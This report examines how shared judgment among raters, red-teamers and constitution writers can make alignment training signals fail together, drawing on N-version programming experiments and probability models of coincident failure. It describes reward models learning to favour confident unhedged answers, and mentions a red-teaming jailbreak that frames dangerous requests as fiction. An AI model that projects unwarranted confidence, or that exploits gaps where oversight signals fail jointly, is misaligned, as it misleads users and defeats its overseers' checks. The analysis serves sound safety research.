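# Shared Human Judgment as a Common Cause of Error in AI Alignment Training

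## The training signals and the people behind them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of human writing, a stage known as pretraining. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it reproduces the abuse, errors and bad advice in that writing as readily as anything else. The developer therefore adds a second stage, alignment training, to teach the model the behaviour the company wants.

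Alignment training uses several training signals, which are sources of information that show a model which behaviour its developer wants. They include ratings of the model's answers, attack prompts with corrected answers, and written principles. People supply the judgment behind all of these signals, and those people are often similar and work for the same developer. Shared judgment means the beliefs, habits of attention and values that they have in common.

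Using several training signals protects a model against a mistake only if at least one of them penalises it and does not also reward it. This report examines the claim that shared human judgment may cause every signal to reward the same mistake or never penalise it. Shared judgment would then be a common cause, a single factor that makes supposedly separate safeguards fail in the same cases. Engineers call this joint failure a common-mode failure. Even one signal that correctly penalises the mistake may not be enough, because a strong reward from another signal can outweigh a weak penalty.

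Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly. The protection that real safeguards give together depends on where they fall between these extremes.

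### Preference ratings and the reward model

The best-known method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually begins with demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests that people write or select. The developer trains the model to imitate those answers, so the model learns from human judgments of what a good answer looks like even at this first stage.

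The model then produces several answers to each request, and members of the rater pool, the people paid to compare or score outputs, pick the best one. If several people rate the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output raters would prefer. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%.

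In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the main model from moving too far from its starting point. Raters never see most of these answers, because the reward model scores them in the raters' place. The process runs more than once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of commercial systems keep revising the ratings, the test prompts, the safety policies and the reward models.

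The developer makes a good many choices before any rater sees an answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists them: whom to hire, how to word the instructions, how to check the ratings, and how to combine them. He also asks what the ratings are for. Under what he calls the extension model, raters apply the developer's own preferences to cases that the developer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply information that the developer lacks. (His remaining model, authority, treats a representative group of raters as entitled to decide.)

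The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, acknowledged in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If raters are meant to reproduce the developer's judgment, their agreement with the developer is a success, but the developer can no longer use their ratings to find its own mistakes.

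### Red-teaming, constitutions and release tests

Ordinary ratings provide little information about rare or hostile requests, and red-teaming is meant to fill that gap. A red-teamer tries to make the model misbehave, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. When the attempt works, someone writes or chooses a better answer, and the developer adds it to the training data with the prompt. People decide what to attack, whether the output is a failure, and what the model should have written instead. If no red-teamer thinks to look for a kind of failure, red-teaming produces no training examples for it.

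Developers can automate part of this work by having one model generate attacks and another score the results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that reward models underlie automated red-teaming and the repeated filtering of training data. Where reward models are used this way, the raters' habits also influence which attacks count as successful and which training examples are kept.

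A constitution is a developer's written statement of the principles that a model should follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Developers can use a constitution for AI feedback, in which a model applies the principles to rank answers in place of a human rater. But people still choose the principles, and, as Coyne points out, the ranking model learned what the words mean from human writing.

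Many developers now add an intermediate layer, the rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring the answer to one request. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a probability distribution over possible criteria, P(R), and the rubric for a request x as a draw from P(R|x). Taken literally, this means that if the constitution omits a criterion by giving it zero probability, no rubric can include it.

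Some training signals are also made from others. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference ratings as the two dominant kinds of feedback in fields where no program can check the answer. It cites researchers who generate artificial preference data from rubrics and others who train rubric generators on preference data. Two datasets in different formats may therefore record the same judgment.

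The release test comes last. It is a set of measurements, chosen by people, that a developer takes before putting a model into use. It is more a check on training than a training signal, but its results determine whether the developer goes back to fix a fault.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters make mistakes all the time, but most of them need not matter. Suppose an answer deserves a score of q and rater i gives it q + b + e_i, where e_i is that rater's individual error, as likely to be too high as too low, and b is an error that every rater makes. Averaging over n raters shrinks the individual errors roughly in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged. If a typical individual error is 10 points on a 100-point scale, these errors put the average of 100 raters off by about 1 point. But if all the raters also mark a certain style down by 10 points, the average for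 an answer in that style stays 10 points too low, however many raters there are.

The reward model does not correct errors that raters share. Learning a shared error improves its predictions of what raters will choose, because the error follows a pattern in the text. Random slips follow no such pattern, so with enough ratings they have little effect on what the model learns. Developers often test the quality of ratings by measuring how far raters agree, but this test won't expose a shared error, because the error makes raters agree more.

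*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that rating errors can skew in one direction. The researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of human ratings. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out. This does not show that all raters err in the same direction, and the researchers accept that averaging works well enough when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the criterion the same way.

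Shared errors come in two kinds that call for different treatment. A blind spot is a kind of error that a group of people does not notice, and so neither penalises nor tests for. Better information can correct it. For example, a rater will change her rating if she is shown that the medical answer she approved gave the dose in the wrong unit. A value assumption is a view about what is good or acceptable that enters a signal without anyone stating it or arguing for it. People may dispute whether it needs correcting. If a rater is shown that he always favours the answer that puts individual choice above family duty, he may well reply that he was right to do so.

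### A confident answer, followed through every signal

In a hypothetical case, a driver describes a rattle under her car and asks what it is. The description best fits a loose heat shield, but a failing exhaust mount would sound much the same. One answer is "It's the heat shield." The other names the heat shield as the likely cause, mentions the mount, and suggests looking under the car before any long journey. The second answer is better because it expresses as much doubt as the evidence warrants.

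Most raters pick the first answer because it is short and sounds expert, and they have no car to inspect. The reward model learns to score answers without "probably" higher. Red-teamers focus on weapons, insults and leaked personal data, so they don't report the missing "probably". The staff who write the corrected answers use the same brisk style. The people who write the constitution are tired of evasive chatbots and include the principle "be direct", and a model applying it ranks the brisk answer first. A filter built on the reward model discards the hedged examples. The release test checks whether the named cause was correct but gives no credit for stating how certain the diagnosis is.

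Nobody in this example intended to make the model overconfident, and not every signal had to reward overconfidence for that to happen. The ratings encouraged it, and neither the red-team data nor the release test counteracted it. A single test comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it was right would have exposed the fault, because the state of the car does not depend on which writing style people prefer.

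There is evidence for parts of this account. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a bias against hedged wording in human preference data, but raters also chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. A reward model showed the same pattern, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

Fein and colleagues later tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. The preference among wrong answers is the more informative result, because hedging a correct answer makes it less useful. All five models were publicly available, and three came from one family. Large developers' private reward models may behave differently.

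The "be direct" step is the weakest. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section called "Be clear and direct", but *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) also lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, rejects "hedge-everything" help but says Claude should feel able to express uncertainty. So the published documents contain the correction that the imaginary one lacks, though this doesn't settle whether the correction outweighs the raters' habit in training.

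### Four routes to a shared judgment

In the rattle example, the same preference reached several signals, possibly by different routes. The four routes are the same people, the same written guidelines, similar people who never meet, and a model that learns from earlier human labels and then labels data itself.

The same people may work on more than one signal. Coyne recounts that the InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions for raters and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's team also kept a channel for discussing hard cases, although it wanted to leave raters alone. If such researchers later draft principles or choose release tests, whatever they overlook will be missing from those too.

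Written guidelines can carry a judgment between people who have no other contact. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance", and the company has built a test suite that tries to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible. Such a suite can catch a model that departs from the text, but it is much less suited to catching an error in the text, because the same error shapes the test. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* similarly describes that company's document as the final authority, with which all other training must be consistent. Requiring consistency makes sense because contradictory training signals make a model erratic, but it also makes the signals less independent.

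Similar people can make the same mistake without meeting or reading a common text. A rater employed by a contractor and a red-teamer at the developer's head office may have had similar schooling and find the same tone trustworthy. Hiring can increase this similarity. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for applicants. This kind of overlap does not appear on an organisation chart and can be found only by comparing people's judgments.

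A model that labels data can pass on the judgments of people who left the project long ago, because it learned from their labels and its own labels now train its successors. Anthropic describes such a loop, in which Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and later Claude models can learn from both. The company also sought comments on the constitution from earlier Claude models, and the published text lists several of them among its authors, so inherited judgments can also reach the written principles. *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF, whereas Anthropic now trains on documents and chats that fit the constitution and on a varied set of simulated environments.

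The same labelling model can also be used in both training and testing. In one experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a smaller model's answers during training and again on held-out medical tasks. Experts had written the rubrics for the held-out tasks, which brought in some outside judgment. But any tendency Gemini has to over-credit answers, such as by taking a firm tone as a sign that a criterion is met, would have raised the scores both times.

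Software engineers have tried a comparable defence called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on, so one team's mistake doesn't affect the result. The method depends on the teams not making the same mistake, and experimenters have counted how often they do.

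## What the N-version experiments found about shared faults

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s to protect a system from its own software errors. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, independently of one another. A majority vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail on the same input, which would happen about three times in a million. Engineers adopted related schemes for safety-critical systems. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

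Programs are a good place to look for shared mistakes because an experimenter can run them on a million inputs and check every output, which nobody can do with the judgments behind a constitution. Here, a fault is a flaw in a program's text, and a failure is a wrong result on a particular input. Two programs can contain the same fault and still fail on different inputs.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students write the same program, nine of them at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, read simulated radar echoes, checked whether they met fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.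 One condition was whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

All the students worked from the same requirements document and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the document, everyone received the answer. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a single set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them and hidden what the experiment was meant to measure.

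The experimenters then ran the 27 accepted versions on one million random test cases. They checked the results against those of a twenty-eighth program, a trusted reference they called the gold program. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst was correct on 99%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Most of these cases involved two to four versions, and two involved eight.

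Independent programs also sometimes fail together by chance. If version i fails on a fraction p_i of the inputs, the probability that no version fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). If P₁ is the probability that exactly one version fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The observed number of joint failures was 100.51 standard deviations above the number this formula predicts, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson did not print the predicted number, but their statistic implies about 126. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, recalculated it from the individual failure rates and got 127. Joint failures were therefore about ten times as common as expected by chance.

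All the shared faults that the preliminary analysis found involved versions from both universities, which suggests that they did not come from habits that students at one university had picked up from the same teachers. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed on any of the same cases.

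*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of about 700 per million cases for a single version and 40 per million for a group of three with voting. The failure counts in the original paper imply that groups of three independent versions would have averaged about one failure per million. Voting therefore removed most failures, but it left between thirty and forty times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently.

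### What the programmers got wrong

The experimenters traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which occurred in more than one program. Two of the shared faults show how programmers who never spoke to each other made the same error.

Several launch conditions required the program to compare angles. Four programmers compared the cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this works, because over the relevant range a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near zero. For example, the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians are 0.9999995 and 0.999998, which a comparison to five decimal places treats as equal. The programs had to compare numbers to limited precision, so the shortcut gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Although the four versions shared this fault, it rarely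 made them fail on the same case. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but made more than one fail on the same case only eight times.

Another condition was whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by picking one point and measuring the angle there between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, in which the chosen point lies between the others. One version failed 231 times as a result and another failed 37 times. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases, so adding the second to it gave no protection there.

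The faults reported as unshared look like slips of attention. One programmer forgot to assign a value along one path through a function. Another typed y[i] where the formula needed y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. A colleague who made a slip would probably make it somewhere else, so these faults resemble the individual errors that average out across raters. Comparing cosines, on the other hand, is something a capable person does on purpose because it looks neat and correct, and it resembles the error that every rater makes.

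Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures. Some special inputs caused trouble in several parts of the solution, so programmers who made errors in different parts wrote programs that failed on the same cases. They concluded that minor changes to the working environment would do little to prevent this.

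The structure of the launch problem may also explain some of the joint failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the launch program combines many intermediate results with a logical OR, which is true if any one of its inputs is true. Suppose a program has to decide whether any group of points meets a condition. If one group clearly does, the answer is yes, however badly the program handles the rest. A mistake becomes visible only when no other group settles the question, and that happens on the same inputs for every version, so unrelated mistakes tend to surface together. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise joint failures in the launch problem by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and he suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess therefore cannot be used to measure how similarly the programmers thought. The cosine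 and straight-line faults are better evidence of similar thinking, because the experimenters could see the same misconception in several programs.

### Faults inherited from the specification

All 27 programmers in the 1986 experiment read the same requirements document, but Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the shared faults. They had rewritten the document after an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute revealed ambiguities in it. In their opinion, none of the shared faults involved "ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification." They suggested instead that some parts of any problem are harder than others, or that common faults reflect "typical human misconceptions" that ordinary testing does not catch.

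The evidence for specification-level faults, meaning errors, gaps or ambiguities in the requirements that every team may inherit, comes from other experiments, several of which Bishop reviewed. In the KFK experiment, three teams wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. The experimenters found 104 faults, only 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed more than 90% of the other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. A tester who works from an ambiguous specification knows no better than the programmer what was intended.

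In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of another reactor protection program. Every fault that remained when the experimenters compared the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. But five of the seven faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the unclear passages differently, and the other two appeared in two versions. A vague document may leave so much to interpretation that its readers disagree instead of all making the same error, and comparing their work then shows that something is wrong.

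A follow-up to PODS found that some pairs of faults failed together much more often than they would by chance, and others much less often. Most of the pairs that failed together more often came from known problems in the requirements. In some of the pairs that failed together less often, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. Biases in opposite directions can therefore protect a system better than independence does. A probability model by Littlewood and Miller allows for this possibility.

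NASA's second-generation experiment provides the most detailed record of how a poor specification and poor understanding combine to cause shared faults. Twenty two-person teams at several universities wrote a navigation program that interprets signals from an aircraft's motion sensors. An early account, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, reports seven shared faults, most of them trivial, and attributes the only two difficult ones to ambiguities in the specification. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, later gave a longer list with more varied causes. One fault, which affected 15 of the 20 programs, arose partly because the specification did not make clear what to calculate for a sensor that had already failed and partly because the programmers knew too little about the application. Of 26 types of shared fault,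 they attributed eleven mainly to incomplete analysis, ten to missing knowledge and five to poor communication of the requirements. When they included secondary causes, poor communication contributed to eleven.

The NASA teams also, in effect, tried repairing the specification. They added clarifications from the development work, ran more than 1,100 further test cases and corrected the programs. In over 900,000 operational tests after that, Vouk and McAllister found no new specification faults, but they did find shared design faults, including one present in five versions. These faults limited the benefit of voting, and by Bishop's account the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single program.

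In another UCLA experiment, John Kelly and Avizienis tried to remove the shared document by giving their programmers three specifications, one in English and two in more formal notations. The same person had written all three, so their independence was, as Knight and Leveson remark, "syntactic only". Any misunderstanding that person had of the problem would have appeared in all three. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults among their eighteen programs. Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs lowered the average failure rate only from 27% to 20%. That is weak evidence of dependence, because if the programs were independent and each failed 27% of the time, the majority would still fail about 18% of the time.

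The same objection applies when a developer's staff turn their own constitution into rater instructions and then into rubrics. The rewriting may well expose an unclear sentence, but it is unlikely to expose a value assumption that the staff hold.

### Better documents and their price

Two later projects followed a stricter procedure, developed by Avizienis and his colleagues, and found far fewer specification faults. A coordinator collected problems with the specification, sent each correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. In UCLA's experiment with six programming languages, only 2 of 93 faults were shared faults caused by the specification, and Bishop traces these to illegible text and a team that missed an update. In the project that the University of Iowa ran with the aerospace company Rockwell, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The teams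 asked only about 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults.

These results show that careful control can largely remove the document as a source of shared error, at least for small programs with well-understood requirements. They also suggest that independence matters less when the programs are good, because if only one version in twelve is faulty, the others will outvote it, whatever its fault.

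A tighter specification leaves teams less room to write different programs. Knight and Leveson note that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and that the programs had to produce matching intermediate results. They considered the designs identical for practical purposes. If a prescribed algorithm had been wrong, every team would have implemented the same error.

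The experiments thus separate two common causes of error that need different remedies. One is a shared document, which in alignment training corresponds to the written guidelines that raters, red-teamers and the writers of release tests receive. A wrong sentence in the guidelines can put the same error into all their work, and correcting it can remove the error from all of it at once. The other cause is similarity between people, such as raters and red-teamers who think alike but never meet. Editing the guidelines may do nothing about the errors these people share, because the guidelines may already be right. NASA's specification stated explicitly that programs should keep only 12 bits of each sensor reading, and 11 of the 20 programs still got this wrong.

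The N-version experiments are an imperfect match for alignment training. A programmer who misses an instruction about sensor readings has a blind spot and will accept the correction. None of these experiments contains a value assumption, since no programmer would defend the claim that points forming a 180-degree angle are not in line. Also, unlike the programs, training signals do not have equal votes.

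### The argument over the 1986 result

Avizienis and his former students Michael Lyu, Mark Joseph and Kelly criticized the 1986 experiment for years. They mainly argued that it had not tested N-version programming at all. Avizienis wrote that its results reflected the experimenters' own "casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The critics also objected that the requirements ran to only six pages, that 200 acceptance test cases were too few for software of this kind, and that the students had followed no strict rules for communication. They argued that a better process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

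Knight and Leveson replied to each criticism. They had deliberately kept the specification short, stating what the program should do but not how, to give the versions more room to differ. Their programmers had tested their own work before the acceptance test, and the resulting programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Experience did not prevent shared faults either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

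Knight and Leveson's most effective reply was that the UCLA researchers had not tested whether programs failed together more often than chance would predict. The six-language study reported that identical faults were rare, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a list of faults does not show whether failures are independent. The NASA researchers, including Kelly, did run the test on programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and they also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

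The critics have no good answer on independence itself, but they have a better case for the value of a careful process, which the Iowa and Rockwell project supports. Knight and Leveson doubted even this, arguing that people who write tests are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs, so more testing may leave shared faults in place. UCLA's own figures fit that suspicion. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Later testing found only five more, two of which were identical. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they follow the pattern of the KFK experiment, where testing removed most of the ordinary faults and left most of those that came from the specification.

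Knight and Leveson's 1986 conclusion was narrower than the dispute over it suggests. They said that independence did not hold for the program they tested, and that other programs might behave differently. They also said that calculating the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence may give too high a figure, but they did not say that the method was useless.

### Faults that no comparison can reveal

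Shared faults can be counted only by comparing the programs' answers with each other or with a reference program. Comparing the versions with each other can't reveal a wrong answer that they all give, and if the reference program gives the same answer, the experiment counts it as correct.

Vouk and McAllister give a formula for the probability that a test reveals a disagreement when programs are tested against each other without a reference program. It simplifies to q(1 − γ), where q is the probability that at least one version is wrong on a given test and γ is the probability that, in that case, all the versions give the same answer. If q is 0.005 and γ is 0, about 600 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement. If γ is 0.999, it takes about 600,000 tests, and if γ is 1, no number of tests is enough.

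A shared fault can still go undetected if the reference program contains it too. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 of their programs, including the gold program they used as the reference, may have contained a common fault that nobody detected. They thought this very unlikely, because the gold program had already run on several million cases and reviewers had examined it closely. They also observed that any such fault would only strengthen their conclusion, which is true because the experiment was designed to show that shared faults exist. For someone relying on the programs, this possibility means that the number of known shared faults is a minimum.

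Reference programs contain faults. In the NASA experiment, people inspecting the code and its output found one in the golden program, and the researchers had to correct it and add test cases for the functions it had missed. In the PODS follow-up, comparison with another set of programs exposed a common fault in the versions that researchers on the first project had considered perfect, which Bishop reports was caused by an incorrect acceptance test. In both cases, finding the fault required something that did not share the error, such as a fresh reading of the code or a program with a different development history.

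A release test that a developer derives from its own written principles has the same limit. Bishop warned that relying too much on diverse software could produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". He recommended using diversity at a higher level, such as adding a second protective system that works differently, so that the plant's safety does not rest on one set of requirements.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

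In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original requirements for the 1986 task to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools to write and run code. They used five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked every combination to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test and were then run on one million random cases.

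Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was much larger within each language. The 13 Pascal versions, for instance, failed together 419 times, when about three were expected. The Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for the three languages but the same kind of excess.

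Versions written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems. The agents had not communicated with each other, but their models had learned from overlapping text, and some of the models belonged to the same family. Models from different companies may therefore have learned the same human habits.

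In the paper's fault analysis, most failures came from two launch conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that checks only the larger circle will report that they do not. The requirement is unambiguous, and the agents made a geometric mistake, much as the students had done with the straight line. The paper's abstract nevertheless links many of the joint failures to places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous", and its conclusion refers to specification weaknesses.

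Ron and colleagues found one real ambiguity in the requirements, which didn't specify whether a program should measure the angle at a point from the inside or the outside. Both readings give the same decision in exact arithmetic, but the prescribed method of comparing numbers with limited precision can make the decisions differ in very close cases. Some versions built with Google's Gemini used the outside angle, while the reference program used the inside one. The experiment counted the resulting disagreements as failures, although the same outputs might have passed with a different reference program.

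Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. But voting helped more with some errors than others. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and voting removed almost all of its errors because the other versions rarely shared them. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, the same number as the joint failures within each language. This suggests that two or three versions in those groups made the same mistake about the circle, so their wrong answer won the vote.

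None of the admitted versions from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so a single Codex program would have done better on this task than the average vote. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and generated one program per configuration, which gives no reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. The result still shows that adding more versions is not always the best use of effort. Knight and Leveson had made this point when they complained that hardly anyone had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing.

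## The probability of several signals failing together

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance. A year before those results appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if no programmer influences another, because some cases are harder than others.

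### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Imagine all the programs that programmers of a certain kind might write for a task, and let t(x) be the proportion that would fail on case x. If 30 out of 100 would fail, t(x) is 0.3. Later writers call t(x) the difficulty of x. Two programs that come from separate random draws both fail on x with probability t(x)². The probability that they both fail on a randomly chosen case is therefore the average of t(x)² over all cases, written E[t²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

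P(both fail) = E[t]² + Var(t).

Assuming independence gives a figure of E[t]², which leaves out Var(t). Var(t) is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so the figure is then too low.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with an imaginary program with only five possible inputs. One of them arrives 99% of the time, and no programmer gets it wrong. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the formula gives 0.37%, 110 times as much. If one program has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the first failure means the input was one of the difficult ones.

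Robin Hughes reached the same result for hardware in a 1987 model. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, all pumps of that type fail in 10% of conditions and none fail in the rest, so the second pump is useless.

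Failures can be correlated even when they are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on two cases in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would go wrong less than once in a billion cases. With the variation in difficulty that they assumed, it takes seventeen programs to do as well. Eckhardt and Lee chose the figures because they had no data on how difficulty varies.

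Adding programs can make a majority vote less accurate. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. The figure approaches 100% as the number of programs grows.

The model also covers similar people who never meet. Developers who went to similar schools and use the same reference books may have the same "mental blind spots" (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*). In the model, these blind spots are cases with a high t(x), and keeping the developers apart does not lower it.

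### A hypothetical with three signals

For training signals, t(x) can stand for the probability that a signal errs in situation x, meaning that it fails to penalise the wrong behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ratings, red-team data and a constitution each err with probability 0.01 in 95% of situations and with probability 0.6 in the other 5%. The hard 5% might be requests like the one about the rattling car, where people like a confident answer too much. Suppose also that the three signals err independently within any one situation.

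Each signal errs in 3.95% of situations overall (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6). The table shows how often all the signals err at once, with a fourth signal of the same kind added for comparison.

| Number of signals | All err, assuming independence | All err, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.08% |
| 4 | 0.0002% | 0.65% |

With three signals, joint failure is about 175 times as common as it would be if the signals were independent. Nearly all joint failures happen in the hard situations, where the probability that all three signals fail is 0.6³, or 21.6%. A developer who tested only the easy situations would find all three wrong about once in a million cases and might conclude that combining them protects very well against error. It would take fourteen signals of this kind to make joint failure as rare as it would be with three independent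 ones.

A majority vote across the signals would be wrong in 3.3% of situations, hardly better than the 3.95% for a single signal.

In this example, halving the error rate in the easy situations would leave the triple failure rate at 1.08%, while halving it in the hard situations would cut the triple failure rate to an eighth, about 0.14%. The excess over independence depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the signals erred with probability 0.2 in the hard situations instead of 0.6, triple failures would be about 54 times as common as under independence.

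### Signals that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If process A has difficulty t_A(x) and process B has difficulty t_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[t_A]E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than independent processes would. They never fail together if, on every case, at least one of them has no chance of failing.

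Suppose that half of a model's bad medical answers give a dose in the wrong unit and the other half insult the patient. Raters miss 40% of the wrong units and 2% of the insults. A simple program that checks units misses 2% of the wrong units and every insult. Overall, raters miss 21% of the bad answers and the program misses 51%. If these failures were independent, 10.7% of the bad answers would get past both. Only 1.4% do, because the program catches nearly all the wrong units and raters catch nearly all the insults. The program therefore adds a lot of protection, even though it misses about half of the bad answers on its own.

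Giving people different jobs does not by itself make the covariance negative. If raters and red-teamers both find confident prose trustworthy, overconfident answers are hard for both to catch. Forced diversity, which requires different methods or backgrounds, helps only to the extent that the people or methods find different cases hard.

Littlewood describes identical processes as the worst case, other things being equal. This is because (t_A − t_B)² can't be negative, so E[t_A t_B] can't exceed the average of E[t_A²] and E[t_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If those two pairs are equally good, mixing the processes cannot hurt. But if A is much better than B, two products of A may be safer than one of each. A developer would gain nothing by replacing careful raters with careless ones merely because they are different.

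### An influence that reaches both developments

The model so far applies to two versions whose producers have no contact and no common source of random error. In practice, the producers often receive the same corrections, use the same tests or face the same deadline. Salako and Strigini extended the model to include these common influences, treating them as random because nobody knows in advance how they will turn out.

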